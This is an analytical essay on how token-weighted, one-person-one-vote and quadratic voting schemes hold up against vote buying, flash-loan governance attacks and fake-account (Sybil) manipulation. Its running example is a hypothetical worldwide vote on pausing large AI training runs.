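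The share of tokens held by the top three or top ten holders is a better guide to who can win a vote than the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when all accounts hold the same amount, to nearly 1, when one account holds everything. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports Gini coefficients above 0.99 for token holdings at Uniswap, Compound and two other large DAOs. These figures make power look more concentrated than it is, because anyone can open an account, and thousands of accounts with a few leftover tokens raise the coefficient without giving the largest holders any more power.

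Even that share is approximate, because researchers count accounts, not people. An exchange's account may pool the tokens of thousands of customers, which makes ownership look more concentrated than it is, while an investor who spreads tokens across twenty accounts makes it look less concentrated. Voters don't have to identify themselves, so nobody can say exactly how few people control the result.

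Delegation was supposed to help small holders by letting them lend their voting weight to someone who follows the debates. In practice it often concentrates power further, mainly because most DAOs let an account delegate to only one other. In a fifth of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, the top ten accounts' share of voting power was more than 5 percentage points larger when measured by delegated votes than by direct votes. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the gap was 19.5 points. In about 40 percent of the DAOs with delegation, the gap was negligible. The exception was 0x Protocol, where holders can divide their weight among several delegates and delegation made power less concentrated.

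### Bought and borrowed votes

Because tokens are tradable, an attacker can buy control. One user of Aave, a lending service, bought a large number of its tokens just for the voting period on two proposals that threatened the service's stability. Pahari and colleagues also cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs. In 10 of them, the attackers bought enough tokens on the open market to pass a vote giving themselves the treasury.

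In November 2023 an attacker accumulated tokens in Indexed Finance, an investment DAO that had lost most of its active voters. According to Pahari and colleagues, a prominent member raised the alarm and many holders voted against the attacker's proposal at the last minute. Bennett and colleagues add that the DAO had to burn its treasury so that there was nothing left to steal.

Borrowing voting power is cheaper than buying it. A flash loan is borrowed and repaid within a single blockchain transaction, so the lender needs no security. In April 2022 an attacker used flash loans of about $1 billion to take over Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. A day earlier, the attacker had submitted a proposal to send the project's reserves to an account the attacker controlled. Beanstalk's rules allowed a two-thirds majority to execute a proposal after one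 day, and they counted each account's voting weight at that moment instead of using an earlier snapshot. In one transaction, the attacker deposited the borrowed money, received more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, emptied the reserves and repaid the loans. The project lost roughly $180 million.

An earlier snapshot would have blocked this attack, because a flash loan leaves no tokens in the borrower's account once the transaction is over. It would not stop someone from voting with tokens borrowed for a few days. Either kind of loan gives the borrower votes without a lasting stake, so the argument that voters bear the losses does not apply.

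Attackers don't always need a majority of the tokens. In May 2023 an attacker copied a legitimate-looking proposal at Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments, and added a hidden routine to its code. After the proposal passed, the attacker drained funds from the treasury. Most of the holders who voted on it probably hadn't checked every line of the code.

### When a large holder gains from a bad decision

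The *Management Science* article models the conflict between one large holder, a "whale", and many small ones. The whale can propose a change that benefits it privately but makes the service worse for everyone. All the small holders vote against it, so the whale must hold half of all the tokens to win. It goes ahead only if

B > θPy + C

Here B is the whale's private benefit, y is the number of tokens it already holds, P is the value of a token before the change, and θ is the fraction of that value the change would destroy. So θPy is the whale's loss on those tokens. C is the extra cost of buying the missing votes and selling all its tokens later. The cost of a trade grows with the square of its size, because large purchases push the price up and large sales push it down.

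A whale with 10 percent of the tokens would need to buy another 40 percent to reach half, while one with 40 percent would need to buy another 10 percent. The larger whale's purchase costs a sixteenth as much, but the loss on its existing tokens is four times as big. A whale that already has more than half doesn't need to buy any, and each extra token it holds adds to its loss. The danger is therefore greatest at intermediate levels of ownership, at least when tokens are costly to trade. The model probably overstates how much a whale needs to buy, since most small holders don't vote.

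The data mostly fit the model. The researchers measured concentration by squaring each voter's share of the vote and adding up the results. When this index rose by one standard deviation, the value of customers' deposits grew 3.9 percentage points less per week. This is a correlation, and deposits in these services vary widely for other reasons. A service in trouble might also lose its small voters first, which would raise the index.

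One proposed remedy is to make voters lock up their tokens, so that a large holder can't sell before the price reflects the damage. Deposits in DAOs that did this grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week. Pahari and colleagues also found that no DAO with locked tokens in their sample had suffered an attack by someone buying votes.

But lock-ups can last up to four years, and many holders who don't want to wait that long hand their tokens to an intermediary. It locks up the tokens, casts the votes and gives the holders a tradable substitute that still pays an income. One intermediary, Convex, now has 53 percent of the voting power in Curve, a trading service. Other intermediaries have 57 percent in Angle and 65 percent in Balancer. The lock-up keeps out raiders who want to leave quickly, but it has also put each of these DAOs largely under the control of a single organisation.

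### Who governs Bittensor

*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a catalogue of 306 projects that combine AI with blockchains. One of the best-known such projects is Bittensor, a network that pays people in a token called TAO for AI work such as training models or answering queries. It consists of subnets, smaller markets that each specialise in one task. CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO* put the network's market value at about $3 billion.

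TAO holders had some power to govern the Bittensor network until it abolished its Senate, and they may get some back.

| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who must approve | Power of the largest stakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former (rules of 2024) | Triumvirate of three foundation employees | More than half of the Senate | Refuse a proposal |
| Current (2026) | Triumvirate | Two of the three Triumvirate members | No vote |
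| Planned | Up to 20 appointed proposers | Two of the three Triumvirate members | Help cancel a proposal during a short review |

Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) presented the Senate as the first stage in moving control from the foundation to the community. The Senate had twelve seats. Bittensor required a member to have more than 2 percent of all staked tokens, counting those that other people had delegated, and a newcomer with more stake could displace the smallest member. (Staking means committing tokens to the network, usually in return for income.)

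Bittensor's Senate no longer exists. The project's own documentation, *Governance*, states that "there is no on-chain voting today". According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, any two of the three Triumvirate members can upgrade the network's software without consulting stakeholders. The members work for the Opentensor Foundation, which has not published their names. Even someone who held a majority of TAO, the network's token, would have no formal vote on an upgrade.

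Stakers can still influence how much newly created TAO each subnet receives by choosing where to stake their own. In effect, this is a continuous token-weighted vote on which AI work gets paid. Stakers can use it to reward subnets they expect to be profitable, but not to set safety rules for the models that subnets produce.

In April 2026, Covenant AI, which ran one of Bittensor's most prominent subnets, left the network and accused co-founder Jacob Steeves of trying to regain control over its work. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, the company said the three-person arrangement only looked like distributed governance. TAO fell 15 percent. Covenant had its own quarrel with Steeves, but the documentation supports its narrower point that three people hold the keys.

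In June 2026 Steeves published a roadmap that aims to decentralise the network fully by about December 2027. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) would have the Triumvirate approve each proposal before up to 32 reviewers could object. Sixteen seats would go to the largest stakers and sixteen to the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices. An approved proposal would take effect after a day or two unless at least 51 percent of the reviewers voted to cancel it. If 32 different accounts filled the seats, cancelling would take 17 votes, so the sixteen stakers couldn't stop a proposal alone. They also couldn't make proposals, because the network's administrators would appoint the proposers.

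Large investors would have a good chance of getting those seats. Yuma, a subsidiary of the crypto investment company Digital Currency Group, says it has more than $200 million staked on the network, according to Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*. If the network is still worth about $3 billion, that is nearly 7 percent of all TAO and far more than the old Senate required.

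### What AI token holders have voted on

Other AI projects have held real token votes, mostly about the tokens themselves. In 2024 three of them, SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, agreed to form an alliance and merge their tokens into one. Token holders at SingularityNET and Fetch.ai approved the plan that April. The projects remained separate organisations with their own leaders. Ocean left the alliance in October 2025, amid a public quarrel with Fetch.ai over what Ocean had done with tokens set aside for its community.

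In September 2026 holders of ZetaChain's token voted to close its blockchain and move the token to another blockchain, Solana. ZetaChain's developers had turned to building an AI app and no longer wanted to maintain a blockchain. The Block's *ZetaChain votes to shut down Layer 1 network* (2026) reported that 99.4 percent of the votes were in favour and that participation was 58 percent, above the required 40 percent. That turnout is high for a DAO. But the developers wrote the proposal, and they will decide when to hold a second vote on the closing date and on how holders can claim their new tokens.

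None of these votes asked holders how an AI system should behave, what tests it should pass or when its developers should stop. This isn't surprising, since people who buy a token mostly care about its price. They have reason to support a safety measure if an accident could ruin the project, and to oppose it if it is expensive and the harm would fall on outsiders.

### The example vote with tokens

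Suppose the organisers of the worldwide vote gave each of the 100 million voters one token, and nobody traded. The proposal to stop training above a set scale would fail by 48 million to 52 million, as it did when each person had one vote.

If people could sell their tokens, a rich supporter of the pause could buy 2 million from people who would have voted no, making the count 50 million on each side. At $10 a token, this would cost $20 million. The buyer wouldn't need fake accounts, because these rules allow buying votes.

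The companies that train the models have more money and more at stake. Suppose the organisers issued a billion tokens, gave 400 million to the public (four each) and sold 600 million to AI companies and their investors. That would leave the big buyers with a majority, as the ten largest holders have in most of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied. If all the buyers opposed the pause, the result would be:

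4 × 48 million = 192 million yes

4 × 52 million + 600 million = 808 million no

Even if all 100 million people wanted the pause, they would lose by 400 million to 600 million.

The buyers might not all agree. A company that had fallen behind might welcome a halt to the largest training runs, and a charitable fund might buy tokens to support one. If the buyers split evenly, the public would decide the matter, by 492 million to 508 million, but only because the buyers happened to disagree.

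The *Management Science* model suggests that this electorate would be easier to capture than an ordinary DAO. A token in a lending service loses value if the service fails, which gives a large holder some reason for restraint. A token that only carried a vote on AI policy would have little value to lose, so θPy in the model would be close to zero, while B, the profit from continuing to train, could be enormous. Locking up the tokens for several years wouldn't help much, because a company that wanted to block every future pause would have no reason to sell.

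Organisers could prevent all this by giving each person one token and forbidding sales and loans, but that would amount to one person, one vote. They would also need to check that nobody collected two tokens, because claiming free tokens under several names would add votes, even though splitting tokens among several accounts does not. An attacker who posed as 4 million people when the organisers handed out the tokens would receive 4 million votes, enough to tie the result.

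## Why counting each account once invites fake accounts

Unlike token-weighted voting, one-person-one-vote gives an actor an extra vote for every extra account. The organisers therefore need either a way to tell which accounts belong to the same actor or a way of counting votes that makes extra accounts useless. Computer scientists have proved that both are hard.

### Douceur's argument

The basic argument comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which considers computer networks whose members store files or do calculations for one another. Such a network guards against faulty or hostile computers by giving the same job to several of them. The precaution fails if those computers are really one computer using several names.

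In Douceur's model, participants know each other only through messages. A participant who wants to know whether two names belong to different participants can ask a trusted agency, run a test, or take the word of others. Douceur showed that without a trusted agency, neither tests nor vouching will work in practice.

A test that two accounts belong to different participants has to demand something one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. But the puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 1,000 times that participant's computing power can solve 1,000 of them in the time allowed and pass as 1,000 participants. In a worldwide vote, the puzzles would have to be easy enough for a cheap phone. This would favour the companies that train the largest AI models, which the vote was meant to restrain, because they have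 far more computing power than a phone.

Everyone must also take the test at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can use one computer to pass it under one name after another, without limit. For the example vote, 100 million people across all time zones would have to solve their puzzles at once.

Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose the system accepts any newcomer whom 100 existing members vouch for. A hundred dishonest members can then vouch for as many invented newcomers as they like. Even a single attacker with an ordinary computer can get many fake names accepted if members test newcomers at different times. The attacker passes each group's test under a different name, and each group honestly vouches for the name it tested. With 100 million honest members, this would produce a million names.

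Douceur concluded that a system without an agency would need participants with nearly identical resources, tests that everyone took at the same time, and more participants vouching for each newcomer than there were dishonest participants in the whole system. He thought these conditions unrealistic on a large scale. His argument doesn't apply to people who meet in person, because his model leaves out direct physical contact.

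Many systems implicitly depend on an agency. Douceur's example was a storage network that named each computer after its Internet address, and so relied on ICANN, which coordinates those addresses. ICANN's own election similarly relied on the world's postal services. A vote that allowed one account per phone number would rely on telephone companies, and would be only as good as their limits on numbers per customer.

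Appointing an agency doesn't fully solve the problem either. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no way for the agency to ensure that each participant got exactly one identity. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, repeats two objections from earlier research, that it is hard to establish one agency everyone in the world trusts and that having to hand over sensitive information puts people off. Iris scans and government identity documents are attempts to get around these problems.

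### How cheap extra accounts are

Many online systems identify a participant by a pair of cryptographic keys, a private one for signing messages and a public one for checking the signatures. *TwoStepDemocracy* (Verlaan and Pouwelse, 2026) notes that one actor can generate many such pairs at negligible cost. A valid signature proves that the holder of a key cast a vote, but not that the holder has no other keys.

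Websites often add a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Porcelli cites research showing that by 2010 people were solving these puzzles for pay, at prices as low as a dollar per thousand, and that programs can now solve them too. At a dollar per thousand, an attacker could get 4 million accounts past the puzzles for $4,000, while a buyer in the example token vote needed $20 million to produce a tie. The organisers could also demand a phone number or a postal address, which would raise the price of each fake account, but each demand would exclude some honest voters.

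Ordinary users create many extra accounts even when no vote is at stake. According to Porcelli, Meta estimates that about 10 percent of its monthly active users are duplicate accounts and about 4 percent are false ones. Most of the duplicates probably belong to people who forgot a password or keep a separate account for work, and few of these people would vote twice. But a consultation through chatbots, such as the one Landemore proposed, would start with a user base that includes similar duplicate and false accounts.

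### Two floods of false names

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required Internet providers to treat all traffic alike. The FCC did not check who was commenting, and it received large numbers of comments under false names. Some people found their names and addresses on comments they had never written, and researchers noticed that many comments shared the same wording. Investigators for New York's attorney general later traced many of the false comments to two sources. Contractors for a campaign that broadband companies had paid for submitted comments in the names of people who had not agreed to them, and a college student on the opposite side of the argument used software to submit comments under invented names.

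In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Anyone could sign through a web form. The published list soon included people who had not signed, among them Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly denied signing. The institute removed false names and held back new signatures while its staff checked them.

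In both cases, detection relied partly on real people noticing that their names had been used. Nobody complains when an attacker invents a person, and an attacker who used AI to vary the wording would have left the researchers less to find. A secret ballot would hide even more, since the public would see neither names nor reasons. Both floods were also easier to discount than fraudulent votes would be, because the FCC did not have to follow the majority of comments, and a letter with some false signatures still has its genuine ones. A binding vote has to produce one result, with any false votes counted in it.

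### Voting rules that make extra names useless

If organisers can't keep false names out, they might count the votes in a way that gives nobody a reason to use them. A voting rule is false-name-proof if no voter ever gains by casting additional votes under other names, whatever the other voters do. Majority rule is not false-name-proof, because one more vote can break a tie. With two options, it does meet a weaker condition, that nobody can gain by voting for the option they like less.

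Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out which rules are false-name-proof when extra names cost nothing. He also required that nobody should do better by staying at home, and that the rule should treat all options alike. For two options, the best such rule is:

- If every vote is for the same option, that option wins.
- Otherwise, a coin toss decides.

Let P(x, y) be the probability that yes wins with x votes for yes and y votes for no. Suppose there is one yes voter. If a second yes vote raised the probability, that voter would cast it under another name, so P(2, y) can't be higher than P(1, y). It can't be lower either, or a real second yes voter would do better not to vote. The same reasoning applies to each further yes vote, so P(1, y) = P(2, y) = P(3, y) and so on. It also applies to no votes. Every contest with at least one vote on each side must therefore have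 the same odds as one vote against one, and a rule that treats both options alike must give each a 50 percent chance.

In the example vote, a coin toss would decide a split of 48 million to 52 million, and also a split of 99,999,999 to one. Adding more options doesn't help much, because the rules Conitzer found then either pick one option at random, or pick two at random and apply the same test to them.

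The organisers could drop the requirement to treat both options alike, and let the pause take effect only if every voter wanted it. Nobody would gain from voting under extra names, but one person in 100 million could block the pause. The organisers could also let it take effect if anybody wanted it, but this is no better, because one person could then impose it on everyone else.

### When extra votes cost something

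Conitzer's result depends on extra names being free. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (2008), Wagman and Conitzer assumed instead that each voter's first vote is free and each extra vote costs c, a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. If a voter would pay $10 to see their side win and an extra vote costs $1, c is 0.1.

Under the best rule for two options, a unanimous side still wins. If both sides have votes, the side that is ahead wins with probability

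½ + c × (its lead in votes)

until this reaches 1, and then it wins for certain. Each extra vote raises the probability of winning by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. If c is 0.15, a side that leads by three votes to two wins 65 percent of the time, and one that leads by five to one always wins.

The rule tosses a weighted coin only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c) votes. Wagman and Conitzer proved that as the number of voters grows, the probability that the rule picks the side with more supporters approaches 1, because very close results become rare. Their *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (2014) extended the analysis to other patterns of cost.

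The difficulty with a worldwide vote on AI is that c depends on how much winning is worth, which varies enormously. Suppose a company values the freedom to keep training at $1 billion. For the lead of 4 million votes in the example to be decisive, c would have to be at least one eight-millionth, so an extra vote would have to cost the company at least $125. If an extra vote cost only a tenth of a cent, for a CAPTCHA, the rule could give the side with 52 million votes only a 50.0004 percent chance of winning. The organisers would have to set the rule for the richest and most determined participant, even though almost no voters would cheat.

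Groups make this harder because their members can share the cost. Suppose c is 0.15 and two voters on each side have voted honestly. If the two yes voters agree to cast one extra vote each, yes leads four to two and its chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 percent. Each yes voter gains 0.3 and pays 0.15.

Wagman and Conitzer therefore looked for the best rule under which no group would gain either. If the leading side has x votes and the other side has y, the leader's probability of winning is

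½ + c/y + c/(y+1) + … + c/(x−1)

or 1, if the sum is larger than that. Each further vote adds less than the last, because a larger group has more members to split the bill. For large numbers, the sum is very close to ½ + c × ln(x/y), where ln is the natural logarithm. It depends on the ratio between the two sides and no longer on the size of the lead. With c at 0.1, the 52 million would have a 50.8 percent chance of beating the 48 million. A side would need about 148 times as many votes as its opponents to be certain of winning.

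A larger electorate no longer helps. If c is 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring yes, the rule picks the minority's option at least 40 percent of the time in very large electorates. If c is 0.01, that minimum rises to 49 percent.

Members of a group have to trust each other to pay, which is hard for anonymous strangers. But a trade association already collects money from its members, and the broadband companies jointly paid for their campaign in 2017. Few companies train the largest models, so they could fairly easily agree to do the same.

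Organisers can also reduce the incentive to vote under extra names by checking some of the voters. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer (2007) studied procedures that check whether the votes in selected groups all came from different people and discard some of them if they didn't. Enough of these checks can remove the incentive, even if some voters aren't checked. But Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) observed in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* that organisations that want as many participants as possible are reluctant to impose burdens that drive people away.

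### A protective threshold

Another approach is to assume that some fake votes will get in and try to limit the damage. In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) proposed that changing the status quo should need more than a simple majority, with the extra margin depending on the share of votes that are fake. They wanted a rule under which fake votes could never bring about a change that most real voters don't want, but real voters could still make a change if enough of them agreed. A rule that never allowed any change would meet only the first of these aims.

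To find the threshold, let s be the share of all votes that are fake, and assume the worst case, in which every fake vote supports the change. Real votes make up the remaining 1 − s. If exactly half of them support the change, the total share in favour is

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

If 10 percent of votes are fake, a result must exceed 55 percent to guarantee that it includes more than half of the real voters. With a lower threshold, the fake votes plus slightly less than half of the real ones could be enough to pass a proposal.

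In other words, the change must win by more votes than there are fake votes. If the fake votes oppose the change, this margin makes it harder for real voters to pass it. The last column below shows how much support the change would need in that case.

| Fake share of all votes | Share of all votes the change must exceed | Share of real voters it must exceed if all fakes oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
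| 10% | 55% | 61.1% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 92.9% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |

Once the fake share s reaches one third, the real voters can't pass a change even if they all vote for it, because they cast only two thirds of the votes and need more than that. Their unanimous vote is enough only if 1 − s > (1 + s)/2, which means s must be below one third. The attackers can't force a change on the real voters, but they can block every change.

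The threshold is consistent with Conitzer's theorem because it treats the two options differently and doesn't remove the incentive to cast fake votes. It limits what fake votes can achieve, but only while the organisers know roughly how many there are.

Some decisions set a number, such as the scale above which training must stop. For these, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon proposed ignoring enough of the most extreme votes that fake voters couldn't move the number from its current value against the wishes of the real voters.

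### Which side counts as the existing state

In the example, the 4 million fake votes for a pause made up about 3.8 percent of the total, so the threshold is 51.9 percent, or 54 million votes. The pause has 52 million and fails, as the real voters wanted. One more fake account would have passed the pause under simple majority rule, but it makes no difference here.

Now suppose that a pause is already in force and the vote is on whether to lift it. As before, 52 million real voters want training to resume and 48 million don't. The attacker again favours a pause but registers only 2 million fake accounts. Under simple majority rule, training would resume by 52 million votes to 50 million. With the threshold, lifting the pause requires more than 52 million of the 102 million votes. The proposal falls one vote short, and the pause stays although most real voters wanted to end it.

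An attacker who wants to block a change therefore needs only half as many fake votes as under simple majority rule, because each one adds a vote against the change and raises the margin it needs to win. This helps companies that want to keep training if training is under way at the time of the vote, and supporters of a pause if one is already in force.

The rule assumes that everyone agrees on what the existing state is. That was clear enough in the example Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon used, Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, but it is less clear for AI. If the existing state is the law, then in a country without limits on training, a pause is the change and must reach the threshold. If it is the set of models that already exist, then training a larger one is the change, and its developer should need more than a simple majority for permission. The mathematics doesn't determine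 which definition to use, so whoever writes the ballot decides which side needs more than a simple majority.

One reason to protect the law as it stands is that voters can read it and companies have planned around it. A reason to protect the present set of models instead is that the threshold exists to stop attackers from pushing people into something they can't undo. If the threshold protects the law, fake votes can't impose a pause, but they can help block one while companies build systems that the real voters consider dangerous.

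### Voters who stay at home

The calculation also assumes that every real person votes. If many don't, even a result without any fraud may not reflect what most people want. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, added abstention to the model. Take the whole list of voters, including real people who vote, real people who don't, and fakes. In the worst case, where everyone who stays at home would have voted against the change, a rule can provide both guarantees only if

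3 × (fake share) + 2 × (abstaining share) < 1

If 10 percent of the names on the list are fake, the condition requires that fewer than 35 percent belong to people who abstain. If half belong to abstainers, the condition fails even if no fake account votes. A worldwide vote with 100 million voters out of a billion registered users would fall far short of meeting it.

The condition is milder if the people who vote are a random sample of those who could have:

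3 × (fake share) + (abstaining share) < 1

In other words, fakes must make up less than one third of the votes cast, as before. With a billion real users on the list, 100 million of them voting, and 4 million fakes, the left-hand side is about 0.91, so the condition holds. But people who are offline or afraid of their government don't stay away at random, so the better figure doesn't apply to them.

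Low turnout among real users also makes fakes a larger share of the votes than of the accounts. Suppose a platform with a billion accounts and Meta's estimated proportions held a vote. It would have 860 million real users, and if one in ten of them voted, they would cast 86 million votes. If all 40 million false accounts voted, they would cast 32 percent of the total, just under the limit of one third. If they all opposed a change, more than 83 million of the 86 million real voters would have to support it for it to pass.

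### Estimating the fake share

The organisers have to estimate the share of fake votes before they can set the threshold. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon suggest picking voters at random, checking whether they are genuine, for example by looking at their Facebook profiles, and adding a safety margin to the result. If the organisers checked 1,000 votes and found 100 fakes, the true share would probably lie between 8 and 12 percent. They could then assume 12 percent and require 56 percent of the votes. Checking 1,000 voters thoroughly, perhaps in person, takes far less work than checking 100 million.

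They would have to sample votes, not accounts, for the reason just given. They would also need permission to find out who cast a vote, though not how that person voted, which is a problem if the system promises anonymity. The larger problem is that the estimate includes only the fakes that the checkers recognise. If 10 percent of the votes were fake and the checkers missed half of them, the organisers would measure 5 percent and set the threshold at 52.5 percent. A change could then pass with the support of only 47.3 percent of the real voters.

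Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer, in *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections*, also assumed that organisers can limit false names but can't stop them altogether. They argued that organisers should want a high probability of the correct outcome and a statistical way to judge, once the votes are in, how far to trust the result. In a vote on whether to halt the training of the largest models, publishing such an estimate would help governments decide whether to act on a narrow win.

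## Rules between tokens and persons: quadratic and mixed votes

Token-weighted voting withstands fake accounts but lets rich holders outvote everyone else, while one-person-one-vote gives people equal votes but rewards anyone who registers twice. Some designers seek a compromise by counting money or tokens but giving each extra unit less weight. Others hold a token vote and a person vote on the same proposal and combine the results.

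### How quadratic voting measures strength of feeling

In quadratic voting, casting n votes on an issue costs n squared credits, so two votes cost 4 credits and ten cost 100. The statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl developed the theory, in which people buy votes with money. In other versions, every voter gets the same number of credits to spread over many questions. Democratic members of Colorado's House of Representatives used such a version in 2019, when each had 100 credits to rank spending bills.

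Supporters like quadratic voting because each additional vote costs more than the last. Suppose an extra vote is worth 20 credits to a voter, given how much they want to win and how likely one vote is to decide the result. Their tenth vote costs 19 credits and their eleventh would cost 21, so they stop at ten. A voter to whom an extra vote is worth 60 credits stops at 30. Someone who cares three times as much therefore casts three times as many votes, and the total roughly measures how much everyone cares. If every vote cost the same, the few people who thought the price worth paying would buy as many as they could afford.

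In the example vote, suppose the 48 million supporters of a pause on training feel strongly and cast two votes each, while the 52 million opponents cast one each. The pause passes by 96 million to 52 million. Supporters of quadratic voting would call this a better result than the headcount, because the minority had more at stake.

The argument has two weak points even when nobody cheats. If credits are for sale, a billionaire can buy many votes without caring much about the result. And with 100 million voters, one person's votes are so unlikely to decide the result that a purely self-interested voter would buy hardly any. The number of votes people buy may therefore reflect how much they enjoy taking part or how badly they overestimate their influence. Giving everyone equal credits removes the advantage of wealth, but then the ballot needs several questions, because with only one, voters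 would have nothing to save their credits for and most would spend them all.

Writers on DAOs often use the name "quadratic voting" for a different rule, in which an account's weight is the square root of the tokens it holds. Jump Crypto (2022), part of a trading firm, called this square root voting and recommended it for crypto projects. An account with one token has one vote, and an account with 16 tokens has four. Holders don't spend their tokens and can use the same weight on every proposal, so their number of votes depends only on how much they own and doesn't measure how much they care. The rule is meant to reduce the advantage of large holders, since someone with 100 times as many tokens has only ten times as many votes. Jump Crypto also argued that the rule would make it harder for a majority to attack a minority.

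Both rules rely on each voter having only one account. According to Bennett and colleagues, Lalley and Weyl themselves warned that using quadratic voting for high-stakes decisions without central identity checks was speculative and hazardous.

### What splitting does

Under quadratic voting, a voter who spends 16 credits from one account casts four votes. If the same voter opens 16 accounts and spends one credit from each, they cast 16 votes. Opening accounts usually costs something, so a voter who wants to exploit this has to work out how many to open.

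Let B be the attacker's budget in dollars, c the cost of each account and k the number of accounts, and let a credit cost one dollar. After paying for the accounts, the attacker has B − ck dollars left for credits, or (B − ck)/k for each account. Each account casts the square root of that number, so the total is

k × √((B − ck)/k) = √(k(B − ck))

The expression k(B − ck) is zero when k is 0 and again when k is B/c, because by then the accounts have used up the whole budget. It peaks halfway between, at k = B/2c. The attacker therefore spends half the money on accounts and half on credits, and casts

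√((B/2c) × (B/2)) = B/(2√c)

votes. Doubling the budget now doubles the votes, as it does under token-weighted voting. With a single account, doubling the budget would raise them by only 41 percent.

With $1 million:

| Cost of each extra account | Accounts used | Credits in each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting impossible | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| $1 | 500,000 | 1 | 500,000 |
| $50 | 10,000 | 50 | about 70,700 |

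Making accounts 50 times as expensive cuts the attacker's votes only to about a seventh, because the votes are inversely proportional to the square root of c, the cost of an account. An account would have to cost a third of the budget, about $333,000, before one account gave the attacker as many votes as two.

Suppose that each of the 100 million voters in the example buys one credit and casts one vote, and that a rich supporter of the pause wants to make up the difference of 4 million votes. This would cost $16 trillion from one account. With fake accounts it would cost $8 million if each account cost $1, and about $57 million if each cost $50. If the organisers gave every account the same number of free credits, the supporter would pay only for the accounts.

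### The test on five DAOs

Supporters of square-root weighting replied that splitting tokens across accounts is harder on a real blockchain, where people pay fees to move tokens and to vote, and where a DAO can require a minimum balance. In May 2026, Bennett and colleagues examined whether these obstacles are enough to deter splitting.

They first proved that if an attacker can split tokens among many accounts, the attacker's votes grow at least in proportion to their tokens, whatever formula the rule uses. The attacker can put the same number of tokens in each account, so twice the tokens fill twice as many accounts and yield twice the votes. Fees lower the number of votes per token but don't change this. A minimum balance doesn't help much either. Suppose an account's votes equal the square root of its tokens, and each account needs at least 10,000 tokens. A holder with a million could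 still fill 100 accounts and cast 10,000 votes instead of 1,000, while small holders, whom the rule was supposed to help, couldn't vote at all.

The researchers then took the ten most recent completed proposals, as of April 2026, from each of five DAOs. They recalculated every account's votes under different rules and worked out what an attacker would have to spend to match everyone who had voted. They used token prices and network fees from around the time of each proposal and treated the one-time cost of setting up the attack as negligible.

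| DAO | Average cost with token-weighted votes | Average cost with square-root votes |
|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 |

The square-root rule made attacks more than 1,000 times cheaper in every DAO. At Uniswap, the same $74,900 held in one account would have supplied only 0.38 percent of the votes needed. Attacks cost even less under rules that reduce the weight of large holdings more sharply. With the fourth root instead of the square root, the Uniswap attack cost about $1,300.

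Attacks become so cheap because the rule shrinks the votes of honest holders who keep their tokens in one place. An honest holder with a million tokens has 1,000 votes. If opening an account and voting from it costs a hundredth of a token, an attacker can get 1,000 votes with 200 tokens by opening 10,000 accounts and putting a hundredth of a token in each. Doubling the fees would raise the attacker's cost by only 41 percent. To make the Uniswap attack as expensive as it is under token-weighted voting, fees would have to be about 16 million times as high, and few honest holders would pay them.

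These figures are estimates, since nobody carried out the attacks. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that a visible attack might bring out more voters against it. Honest holders could also split their own tokens, but if they all did, votes would again be roughly proportional to tokens and the square-root rule would only have added fees. The calculation also seems to take the square root of each voting account's total, including tokens delegated by other holders. A DAO that took the square root of each holder's tokens before delegation would give honest voters more votes, so an attack on it would cost more. But with a gap of more than a thousandfold, these corrections would have to be very large to make the rule safe.

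### Which defences help

Bennett and colleagues consider several ways of making splitting more expensive. A DAO could require a refundable deposit for each account, but an attacker would get it back unless someone decided which accounts were fake and confiscated their deposits. The DAO could take its snapshot of balances long before the vote, or give more weight to tokens held for longer, but a patient attacker can prepare the accounts months ahead. Fees that rose steeply with the number of accounts a person owned would work, but to charge them the DAO would need to know which accounts belonged to the same person, which is the original problem.

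If identity checks limit each person to one voting account, a square-root rule reduces the power of the rich. Bennett and colleagues warn, however, that such checks can intrude on privacy and exclude people who can't or won't enrol, and that attackers can collect or buy credentials. The researchers conclude that the checks work only when the credentials cost more than the attacker stands to gain.

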